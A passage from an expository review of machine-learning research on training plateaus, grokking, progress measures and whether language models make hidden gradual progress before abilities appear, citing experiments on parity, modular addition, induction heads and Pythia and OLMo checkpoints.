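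So chance entered through the starting weights, not the order of the examples. A search driven by batch noise would have been no more likely to pick the same five units a second time than any others. This agrees with the earlier finding that runs with the same starting weights finish at similar times even when their batches differ.

### Does extra width help or not?

Barak and colleagues found that widening the network soon stopped shortening training, while Edelman and colleagues found large benefits from extra width. The results are compatible because Barak and colleagues supplied new examples at every step and Edelman and colleagues mostly used a fixed set of examples.

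With unlimited examples, a unit that receives a weak signal can average out the noise by training for longer. A lucky unit saves time, but the network can often learn without one. Once a network is wide enough to contain some reasonably good units, more width mainly prevents unusually slow runs.

The sampling error of a fixed training set is the same on every pass through the data. With 10,000 examples, the error in one entry of the gradient is about 0.007, which is six times the signal for the ordinary unit in the example above but only about half the signal for the lucky one. More training doesn't change these ratios as long as the weights stay close to their starting values. Whether a network has a lucky unit can therefore affect whether it learns at all, as well as how soon.

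The benefit of width may extend beyond parity. On 16 standard tabular classification tasks, wider networks nearly always generalised better from small training sets. Edelman and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary, and they did not check whether lucky units caused the improvement.

### Runs that split into successes and failures

In language models, an emergent ability is one that seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in ability comes from size or luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many models of each size with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

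In one task, transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs formed two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, apart from one abrupt change when the number of layers went from two to three.

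A gradual change in the share of successful runs can look like a sudden jump. Suppose successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 5 per cent, and the share of successes rises from 45 to 55 per cent between one model size and the next. The average score rises only from 43 to 52 per cent, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a breakthrough at that point, or none.

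Some apparent jumps come from scoring an answer with one wrong digit as completely wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, which changes continuously, and found that the runs still formed two groups.

They found a similar split in pretrained language models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of a model with half a billion weights. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows the results for 80 randomisations.

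| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0 in most runs |
| 10% | two groups, one near 0 and one at 25% or above |
| more than 20% | around 25% or above in all runs |

Random guessing among four answers gives 25 per cent, so the runs near zero were not answering in the required format. The split therefore mostly reflects whether a run had learned the format, not general knowledge. A model three times as large showed no such split at 10 per cent, and all its runs scored around 25 per cent or above.

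In another task, small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. Most of the six-layer models learned the grammatical rule and scored 100 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some learned the word-order rule and scored 0. Chance can therefore affect which solution a network finds, as well as when it finds one.

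These experiments compare finished models, so they don't show what happened during training. A failed run may have settled permanently on a different solution, or may still have been on a plateau when training stopped. In the addition task, changing the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating the runs with one varied and the other held fixed would show which of them separates the successes from the failures.

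A mix of successful and failed runs isn't by itself evidence of random search. Even without noise, the idealised parity network of Barak and colleagues fails from half of its possible starts, because the signs of its starting weights decide the outcome.

### A lucky start followed by steady growth

If chance acts mainly through the starting weights, random search explains little of the plateau in sparse parity. Chance would then affect the outcome before the first training step, by giving some units better starting weights than others. During the plateau, those better units would gradually grow. A wider network would have more chances of containing good units at the start, but a longer plateau would not add any.

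Even if progress is steady from one starting point, other starting points may not lead to a solution, and runs may take quite different amounts of time. How much the start matters depends on how the growth works. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, halving the starting strength from 0.001 to 0.0005 lengthens the wait by only about 10 per cent. In the idealised parity network with four blocks, halving all the relevant starting weights makes training take four times as long. Modest differences at the start can therefore produce large differences between runs, even without randomness during training.

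The accounts also have different implications for restarting a run after a long plateau. If training were memoryless guessing, restarting with new weights would neither help nor hurt on average. If every run grew steadily from an equally good start, restarting would throw away real progress. If starting weights vary in quality, a very long plateau is a sign that the run began with poor ones, so restarting may well be faster.

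## When does a progress measure show that progress is real?

If luck acts mainly through the starting weights and training then makes steady progress, something inside the network should change throughout the plateau. Most of the evidence for this comes from progress measures, which can mislead. A researcher may have chosen the measure after seeing the result. The measure may rise in every run, including those that never improve. The jump it seems to precede may come from the scoring rule. Each problem has a remedy, and the most convincing is to change the measured quantity directly and see whether the plateau gets shorter or longer.

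### Measures chosen in hindsight

The restricted and excluded losses depend on the key frequencies, which a researcher can read only from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and write that their measures took a lot of manual work and apply only to small networks on one task. They also have no general threshold for predicting when the test loss will drop.

A measure that can't forecast the jump may still describe it correctly. A more serious worry is that a measure chosen in hindsight can make random movement look like progress. Suppose the weights follow a random walk in a very high-dimensional space, and a researcher later measures how far they had moved toward their final position at each point in the run. The final displacement is the sum of all the steps, so halfway through the run the weights will have covered about half the distance in that direction.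 The curve would rise smoothly from the start, although nothing pulled the weights toward the end point.

A smooth rise in a measure built from the end point is therefore evidence against a sudden lucky guess, but not against wandering. For the addition network, there is other evidence against wandering. The embedding table holds 256 numbers for each frequency, so a walk with no preferred direction would leave all 56 frequencies with nearly the same strength, typically within about 5 per cent of the average. Instead, six frequencies ended up strong and the rest close to zero. The version of the excluded loss that doesn't need the key frequencies also gave similar curves.

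A better remedy is to choose the measure before the training run starts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, a simpler head in an earlier layer that records which symbol came just before each position. Earlier work had identified this dependence, so Howe could use the previous-token head to forecast the emergence of the induction head.

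Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head's score crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before the model learned to copy, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). A training-loss threshold, chosen after the results were known, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the drop in loss had practically begun.

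Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new runs. It predicted that the jump would come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right in all 10 runs with a wider network and fewer repetitions, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. A forecast made without measurements from inside the network would have needed a window nearly six times as wide to cover the original 30 runs.

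The fixed interval failed when the speed of training changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. In the simplest model of wandering, halving the learning rate would quadruple the wait, and smaller batches would shorten it because they add noise. Across 80 runs, the alarm came when about 84 per cent of the time to the jump had passed. A new rule based on this ratio was right in all five runs at a learning rate Howe hadn't tried before.

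These forecasts cover only one ability, which has a known precursor, in very small models. Howe, the only author, recorded the predictions in a public code repository instead of registering them with a third party. Even so, hindsight can't explain why a rule fixed in advance works on new runs.

### Runs that never improve

Weights move even when there is nothing to learn, so Barak and colleagues compared their parity runs with runs on random labels. Any progress measure might likewise change without learning, so it needs to be checked against runs that are certain to fail.

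Howe produced such runs by removing all repeated passages from the language, which left an induction head with nothing to learn. In ten runs of this kind, the previous-token head's score never exceeded 0.061, below the alarm threshold of 0.10. This result was less clean than it looked, because the head was useful only for copying in this language.

Howe therefore designed a second language in which knowing the previous symbol was useful in itself. The previous-token head formed in all ten runs where the induction head couldn't, so each run set off a false alarm. The head's growth was real progress, but on a different part of the task. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same moment. This combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the new language.

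Zero false alarms in ten runs is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a rule with a true false alarm rate of 26 per cent would produce that result one time in twenty. The combined rule gave no false alarms in all 33 of Howe's blocked runs, which lowers the equivalent rate to about 9 per cent.

Controls can also show that a measure depends on the training recipe. In a separate set of grokking experiments, the overall size of the weights forecast generalisation well in normal training. When Howe held that size fixed, the median advance warning it gave fell to zero. Networks could therefore generalise without the usual change in weight size.

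### Does the jump come from the yardstick?

Accuracy can exaggerate how abruptly a network improves. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, show this with a model that has no hidden features to learn. One linear function, the teacher, labels random inputs. Another, the student, is trained to match it by gradient descent, using all the training examples at every step. A prediction counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε.

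If the loss L is the average squared error, accuracy is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and variance L has a square below the threshold ε. Accuracy is 8 per cent when L is 100 times the threshold, 25 per cent at 10 times, 68 per cent at the threshold itself and 95 per cent at a quarter of it. The loss can therefore fall a long way before accuracy improves much.

Training loss and test loss both fall steadily in this model, but the test loss stays higher. If r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, then late in training

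test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √r)².

Training accuracy therefore reaches 95 per cent first and test accuracy follows later. For a strict threshold and a learning rate of η, the delay is approximately

−ln(1 − √r) / [2η(1 − √r)²].

The next table applies these formulas to a model with 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training examples | Test loss divided by training loss | Delay in steps |
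|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 41 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 720 |
| 1,111 | 380 | 56,000 |

With 1,111 examples, the accuracy curves look like grokking because test accuracy reaches 95 per cent tens of thousands of steps after training accuracy does. Yet nothing special happens to the weights at that moment. Levi and colleagues call this kind of grokking an artefact of the accuracy metric.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) describes a related debate about language models. Some researchers hold that models acquire new abilities abruptly, while Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the abruptness to the choice of evaluation metric. Steady improvement can look abrupt when the metric counts only fully correct answers. For example, if an answer has ten symbols and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per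 symbol from 80 to 95 per cent raises the share of correct answers from 11 to 60 per cent.

Both arguments attribute a jump in a score to a loss that was already improving, so they can't explain a plateau in the loss itself. In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the test loss stayed high and flat for 8,000 epochs, and in the original division run it rose for most of the delay. The loss has no threshold that could have hidden an improvement. Levi and colleagues say their mechanism isn't a general theory of grokking, because it doesn't produce a loss that rises before it falls or the special weight structures found in networks that grok. However, they report preliminary results on modular addition that are consistent with their mechanism.

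When the metric causes the jump, the case supports gradual convergence. The linear student moves steadily toward the teacher from the first step, with no noise. The weights can change a lot even while the loss curve looks flat, as in the idealised parity network.

### Changing the measured quantity

A measure can pass all these tests and still track a by-product of learning. To check for this, an experimenter can alter the measured quantity during training. If the quantity contributes to learning, pushing it toward its final value should shorten the plateau and pushing it away should lengthen the plateau. Gopalani and Hu ran this test on the transformer that adds neighbouring numbers.

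The network reads sixteen numbers x₁ to x₁₆, each between 1 and 16, followed by a separator. It then has to output

y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) modulo 17 for the other fifteen positions.

If the input begins 5, 9, 14, the output should begin 5, 14, 6. Gopalani and Hu used a one-layer transformer with one attention head. They removed softmax from the attention because earlier work had suggested that softmax alone can cause plateaus. Each step used 256 new sequences without weight decay, so this is a plateau before fitting.

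In a network that has solved the task, each output draws on the one or two inputs it needs. That makes 31 correct pairs of positions, which follow from the task, so nobody has to inspect a finished network to find them. If Aᵢⱼ is the attention score that output i gives to position j, the attention progress measure is

(sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over the correct pairs) / (sum of |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs).

The absolute values are necessary because scores can be negative without softmax. If the network spread its attention evenly over every position available to it, the measure would be about 0.08.

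During the plateau, the network's output was highly repetitive. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its output symbols matched the next one. Its internal representations of different positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction). Between steps 50 and 150, repetition and similarity declined while attention on the correct pairs rose and the loss barely fell.

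Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the attention scores at the correct pairs by a constant for every output except the first. When they used a factor of 10 from the start of training, the network learned the task sooner, and the similarity of its representations peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they applied the same factor from step 25, 50 or 75, the similarity dropped at once and the network again learned the task sooner.

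With factors of 0.5 and 0.2, the network took much longer to learn and stayed repetitive throughout the longer plateau. It can still reach the solution by making its raw scores two or five times as large to compensate. If attention grows gradually, this extra growth should take extra time, which matches the observed delay.

In another set of experiments, Gopalani and Hu took parts of a finished network, froze them and trained everything else from random weights.

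| Frozen parts | Plateau when the rest trains | Peak similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | long | about 0.95 |
| Embeddings and the weights that set the attention scores | none to speak of | about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | none to speak of | about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward layer | still long | still high |
| Embeddings and output layer | still long | still high |

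The comparison is informative because some parts of the solution barely helped, although giving a network any part might be expected to speed up learning. Frozen embeddings alone left the plateau in place, so the benefit in the second and third rows must come from the attention weights, and learning what to attend to was the slow part of this task.

Handing the network the attention pattern would end a random search as well as a gradual drift, so the interventions alone can't show which one is happening. The steady rise between steps 50 and 150 is evidence of drift, because a network guessing whole patterns would show no partial attention to the correct pairs. Together, the two results are strong evidence of gradual progress in this network. Plateaus also appeared with softmax, with up to six layers, with several attention heads and with plain SGD. Gopalani and Hu do not know why attention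 is slow to learn.

On other tasks, their measure sometimes requires hindsight. They trained a two-layer network to count how often each number occurs in a sequence, and measured only the first layer. They chose that layer because its attention pattern was the one they could interpret consistently across runs, which they could know only after seeing the finished networks.

### Measures that need no knowledge of the solution

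For most tasks, nobody knows the right attention pattern or the key frequencies in advance, so several groups have looked for measures they can compute without understanding the solution.

Clauw and colleagues used information theory to measure how groups of neurons work together. Their measure, the O-information, uses entropy H, which is the uncertainty of a set of variables in bits. For n variables it equals

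(n − 2) × H(all) + the sum over each variable of [H(that variable) − H(all the others)].

A negative O-information means that synergy dominates, so the variables give more information together than separately. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, so they mostly repeat one another. For example, if two bits are random, each written as +1 or −1, and a third is their product, then any two of the three are independent but together determine the remaining one, and the O-information is −1. For three copies of one random bit, it is +1.

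One study trained a network with 250 hidden units on addition modulo 97, grouped the units into ten clusters by similarity, and computed the O-information for every combination of clusters. It used the lowest value as the measure of synergy and the highest as the measure of redundancy. With weak weight decay, synergy rose early, fell, rose again before the network generalised, and declined as test accuracy improved. With stronger weight decay, synergy had one larger peak, and the network generalised directly afterwards.

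Networks with extremely strong weight decay never generalised and had lower synergy. They are only a partial control, because they were also trained differently, and very strong decay might suppress synergy in any network. Clauw and colleagues say that the early peak needs testing on more models and with proper statistics. When they trained the most synergistic clusters on their own with strong weight decay, these generalised in fewer epochs than the full network, but the clusters they had left out didn't perform very differently.

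The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings behave alike. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss decreases. For a single weight w with loss w², the volume shrinks like the square root of the tolerance, so the coefficient is ½. For the flatter loss w⁴, it is ¼. In a large network, researchers estimate the coefficient by letting the weights jitter around their current values and recording how much the loss rises. Gopalani and Hu cite work by Hoogland and colleagues that uses it to explain why transformers learn in stages. Howe points out that this work identifies the stages retrospectively and doesn't forecast when the next one will begin.

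In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measure how much information a network contains. They discard as much detail from the weights as they can while keeping the training loss within a fixed tolerance, then compress what remains. The size of the compressed file is an upper limit on the network's complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that produces the simplified weights. Without the first step, most of the file would be random noise left over from the starting weights.

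Memorising answers should take more information than learning a rule. Storing the answers to the 3,830 pairs used to train the network of Nanda and colleagues would take about 26,000 bits, while a program for modular addition is very short. In the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues, complexity rose while networks memorised, then fell as they generalised. In networks without regularisation (weight decay or a similar constraint), it rose and stayed high, and they never generalised. Only the fall therefore distinguishes the two groups, and it accompanies generalisation, so it offers much less warning than the excluded loss. The fall does suggest that generalising networks become simpler in a sense that doesn't depend on the task. Small weights alone don't guarantee this simplicity, because they can still store fine detail.

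Other measures change earlier. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes one called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Computing it involves taking a step on batch A and then one on batch B, returning to the starting weights, and taking the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points divided by the product of the two step lengths. It is zero when the slopes don't change from place to place, and large where the loss surface is strongly curved.

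On modular arithmetic, the defect rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. It also rose before generalisation in 11 runs on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and in 15 runs on tracking the depth of nested brackets. The share of weight movement along a single direction was less consistent, falling before generalisation on arithmetic and brackets but after it on SCAN. Whether a measure changes before generalisation may therefore depend on the task.

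An early signal isn't necessarily a good forecast. At low learning rates the defect rose almost at the beginning of the run, so the warning covered 90 to 97 per cent of it. The paper fits the SCAN warnings with the formula 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the step at which the network generalises. For any T above about 39,000, the formula gives a warning longer than the run itself. The slowest run took about 115,000 steps, so the formula can't serve as a general forecasting rule. Only two of the 29 runs in these learning-rate tests failed to generalise, too few to estimate how often the signal would be a false alarm.

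The paper also reports interventions in which disturbances that increased the defect made networks generalise about 32 per cent sooner on SCAN and 50 per cent sooner on brackets, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main direction of movement delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. That result is less specific to the defect, because removing part of the gradient would probably slow learning even if the defect played no role.

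Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, give one of the few tests that report false alarms. At every step they record the log-probability that the network assigns to the right answer on each of 100 training examples, and summarise these values by 19 percentiles. They then fit a linear rule to how the percentiles change over a short stretch of training. The measure is the error of this fit, which is small while the network changes in a regular way. An alarm goes off when the error exceeds ten times its usual level in two stretches in a row.

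On new runs of modular addition, the measure ranked grokking runs above non-grokking ones about 93 per cent of the time. The alarm detected four of the five runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps in advance, but it also gave false alarms in six of the twelve that didn't. A more sensitive rule detected all five but raised 11 false alarms, and a stricter one detected two with three false alarms. On another set of random seeds, the original rule detected no grokking runs. Wang and colleagues therefore present it as a way to find periods worth a closer look, not as a general predictor.

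Researchers do not yet agree on which quantity to watch. *ILDR* (2026) proposes measuring how clearly a network's internal representations separate the classes. It argues that the entropy of the weight matrices gives little warning of the transition and that the size of the weights usually changes at or after it. But in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, well before the test loss dropped. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reviews several accounts of grokking as a phase transition, including those of Clauw and DeMoss, and finds them plausible but not in agreement with one another.

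Howe's attempt at a measure that needs no labels shows how easily such a measure can look better than it is. It used the spectrum of the network's internal activity, and in a first validation it gave 34,200 steps of warning. But in a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, it raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise. It had mostly been detecting which runs had received an experimental intervention, and those runs tended to generalise at different times from the others.

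## Is there hidden progress in language model training?

Most of the networks discussed so far learn a single task, so their loss curve has one clear plateau and one drop. A language model learns many skills at once by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss averages over all these skills and usually falls smoothly. If each of 1,000 skills lowered the loss by 0.002 at a different moment, the loss would fall by 2 in total and no single drop would stand out.

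A smooth average loss can hide both a sudden gain on one skill and slow preparation for a later gain. Only the slow preparation is hidden progress in the sense of the parity and addition experiments, but many studies of language models are about sudden gains. During pretraining (the main stage of training, on general text), the model trains on most text about once, so a plateau on one skill usually occurs before the model has fit the training data for that skill.

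A skill can even get worse while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a model with 160 million weights from Pythia, a set of open language models with many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name, in this case Anna. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68. Over the same period, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell below chance and then recovered.

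### Splitting the loss into parts

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) look for sudden gains without choosing in advance which skills to measure. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by token and by the direction in which the parameters move.

1. At regular intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply.
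2. For each token and direction, multiply the slope of the loss by the distance the weights moved, and add a correction for curvature. The result estimates how much that movement changed the loss on that token.
3. Group the tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

Splitting by direction matters because changes can cancel. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the loss on that token stays the same.

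Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digit positions but did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. Only 51 per cent of the tokens in the best of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. By the researchers' definition, 35.5 per cent of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

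However, this definition of a breakthrough is generous, because it sets the start at the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The percentage therefore measures how often the sharpest bend came late but doesn't measure how sharp it was. The method also discards tokens whose loss rose along a direction, which on average were nearly half of all tokens.

In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These results show that a flat or smooth loss can hide separate changes. However, no intervention tested what caused those changes, and a sudden change along one direction could follow either a steady drift or a random search.

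### Plateaus in the first steps

Gopalani and Hu had seen repetitive output and nearly parallel internal representations in small transformers, and they looked for the same signs in early checkpoints of much larger models. They gave each model 100 science questions and let it generate eight tokens per answer. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between representations at different positions was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights from the research institute AllenAI, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

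The resemblance to the small transformers is only a correlation, because Gopalani and Hu changed attention during training in the small networks but not in Pythia or OLMo. The drop in similarity shows that the model's internal states became more varied, which could happen under either random search or gradual convergence.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds an early plateau near the end of warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises to its full value, and attributes it to steps that are too large for the curvature of the loss surface. In a simple valley with curvature h, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. When ηh equals 2, each step lands at the same height on the opposite side, so the loss does not fall. The plateau then comes from the step size rather than from random search or gradual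 convergence to a solution. A researcher who sees an early plateau should rule out this cause before looking for hidden progress.

### What forms before an induction head?

The formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying, is the best-known sudden change inside language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that they form abruptly during the same period that models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models never form them and never substantially develop this ability. The shared timing is a correlation and doesn't show what happened before the abrupt change.

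In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh and colleagues break the mechanism into five computations. Two take place in the previous-token head, on which the induction head depends, and three in the induction head itself, which has to read the right information from each position as well as match and copy. They group the five computations into three interacting subcircuits, and cite earlier work that links such interactions to sudden drops in loss. The two weights in Saxe and colleagues' linear network interact in a similar way.

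Howe used public checkpoints to check whether the previous-token head forms before induction. In Pythia, the previous-token head's score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens of training, about ten times its starting level, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93, and the probability the model gave to the right token in a repeated random sequence was about 16,000 times what it would have been without the repetition. Two generations of OLMo showed the same order. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had the previous-token head but could not yet copy.

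The previous-token head therefore moves first in models that Howe did not train. The timing of the jump is also evidence against guessing. All five Pythia series tested, covering three model sizes, made the jump between the same two checkpoints, at steps 512 and 1,000. A memoryless search, whatever its speed, would finish in that interval at most about a quarter of the time, so the chance that five independent searches would all do so is less than 1 in 1,000. The timing is only weak evidence for or against wandering, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the previous-token head itself grew steadily.

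### Attention to syntax

An experimenter can test whether an early change matters by preventing it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They measured how well its attention connects grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. This measure of attention spiked at the start of the drop, and scores on a grammar test rose sharply later in it.

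Syntactic attention therefore rose before grammatical ability did, but at the same time as the loss dropped. Almost all of the rise happened within a short period, so it isn't evidence of slow progress during the preceding plateau.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective to

ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. The grammar test measures how often the model picks the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

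| Syntactic attention | Loss | Score on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing this attention throughout training prevented the sharp gain in grammar, which is evidence that the attention helps cause the gain. Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for handling complex grammar, but a model with little of it still scored 67 per cent, so a model can learn a good deal of grammar without much of it. The penalty also discourages the model from using the most informative words in a sentence, so it may harm learning in other ways.

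Briefly discouraging syntactic attention made the spike come sooner and grow larger. If the plateau were simply the time this attention pattern needs to grow, holding it back should have delayed the spike. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model meanwhile learned other associations faster, and that these gave it better features for learning syntax. If so, the attention measure would not capture this preparation. Discouraging the pattern for long enough prevented the spike altogether.

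The similar timing across seeds is some evidence against random search, though there were only three runs. The interventions, like those of Gopalani and Hu, do not by themselves distinguish gradual convergence from random search.

### Learning facts about individuals

The clearest evidence of gradual progress comes from a small language model trained on biographies of invented people. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave each person a name and six facts, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained a transformer with 44 million weights on the biographies. To check that the model had not just memorised sentences, they tested it on each person's facts in wordings it had not seen for that person.

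The model quickly learned how common each answer was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible using only these overall frequencies, without information about individuals. It learned which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau. The model has to use a person's name to recall a fact about them, and its attention to the name rose throughout the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this attention was the bottleneck. They saved one model at several points in training, then trained new models from scratch using the saved model's attention patterns instead of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau.

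This experiment shows that attention changes before the loss does and that this change shortens the plateau. It is also evidence against guessing. If the first model had been trying complete patterns at random, its patterns halfway through the plateau should have been no more useful than those at the beginning, but these partly learned patterns gave part of the benefit.

However, the model sometimes moved away from the solution. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the model was learning the overall frequencies, which depend on the type of fact and not on the name, so it attended less to names. Gradual progress on one part of a task can therefore initially undo something useful for another part.

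The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Because each person appears less often when there are more people, this means the plateau ended after the model had seen each person roughly the same number of times. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several biographies of the same person to discover that facts are tied to individuals. They also consider a saddle point as a possible cause. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter.

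*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar plateau when the 160-million-weight Pythia model learned biographies. During the plateau, the model had already learned what to expect from each sentence template, but its knowledge of the people had only begun to change. Here too, a quantity changes before accuracy does, but comparing checkpoints shows only a correlation.

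### Abilities that appear at different times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models trained on ordinary text, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped. The jump came at different times for different seeds. Larger models made the jump sooner on average, and some small models never learned the task.

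To find out what had changed, the researchers took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that solved the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's performance. Apart from its attention patterns, the network must therefore have been largely ready before the ability appeared.

The result is causal, but it somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads with the largest effect on the same prompt. The result also doesn't show whether attention changed suddenly or gradually. Later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a pattern that grew steadily over 900 steps would look abrupt.

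The word "randomly" in their title refers to variation between seeds. As in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, this variation does not imply a random search during training. The paper also reports it in a small transformer trained to predict 16 output bits, each the parity of three of 16 input bits. The loss fell in separate jumps as the network learned individual output bits, in an order that depended on the seed. Adding the correct pattern to the attention scores made the network learn smoothly and almost at once.

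The order in which models learn broader skills may be more stable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models from several families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights and different training data, and finds that skills emerge in a fairly consistent order. Tasks that the models represent in similar ways also improve along similar curves. This fits the idea that models build complex skills from simpler ones. But a random search would also tend to find easy skills before hard ones, so we can't tell from the order alone which account is right.

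### Answers that the model can't yet give

A language model's internal activity may also encode an answer before the model can produce it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tests this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from that activity. For all eight tasks and every model size, a probe could extract the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it.

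The probe can itself learn to some extent, so its success shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points to one reason the model might not use it. Early in training, the readout, a final table that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token, can lag behind the rest of the network. A late jump in performance may then come from the readout, even if the answer formed gradually in earlier layers. Probes can therefore reveal a quantity that changes before performance does, but not whether the weights reached it by gradual convergence or random search.

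### Does grokking occur in pretraining?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that there is hidden progress in language model training, but that it happens separately for different parts of the data. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a few of its subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss fell and stayed low. They then compared when texts were memorised with how the model performed on related test questions in mathematics, code and two other domains.

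Texts reached this point at different times, and the model improved on the matching questions later. This delay was longer for texts that took longer to learn.

This differs from the original grokking experiments in important ways. The model saw most texts only about once, so a low loss on a text need not mean that the model had stored it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the low loss may reflect a combination of things learned elsewhere. Training on the other texts also continued, so the ordinary loss gradient could keep changing the weights after one group had stopped improving. The results therefore don't require weight decay or noise to move the weights through a zero-loss set.

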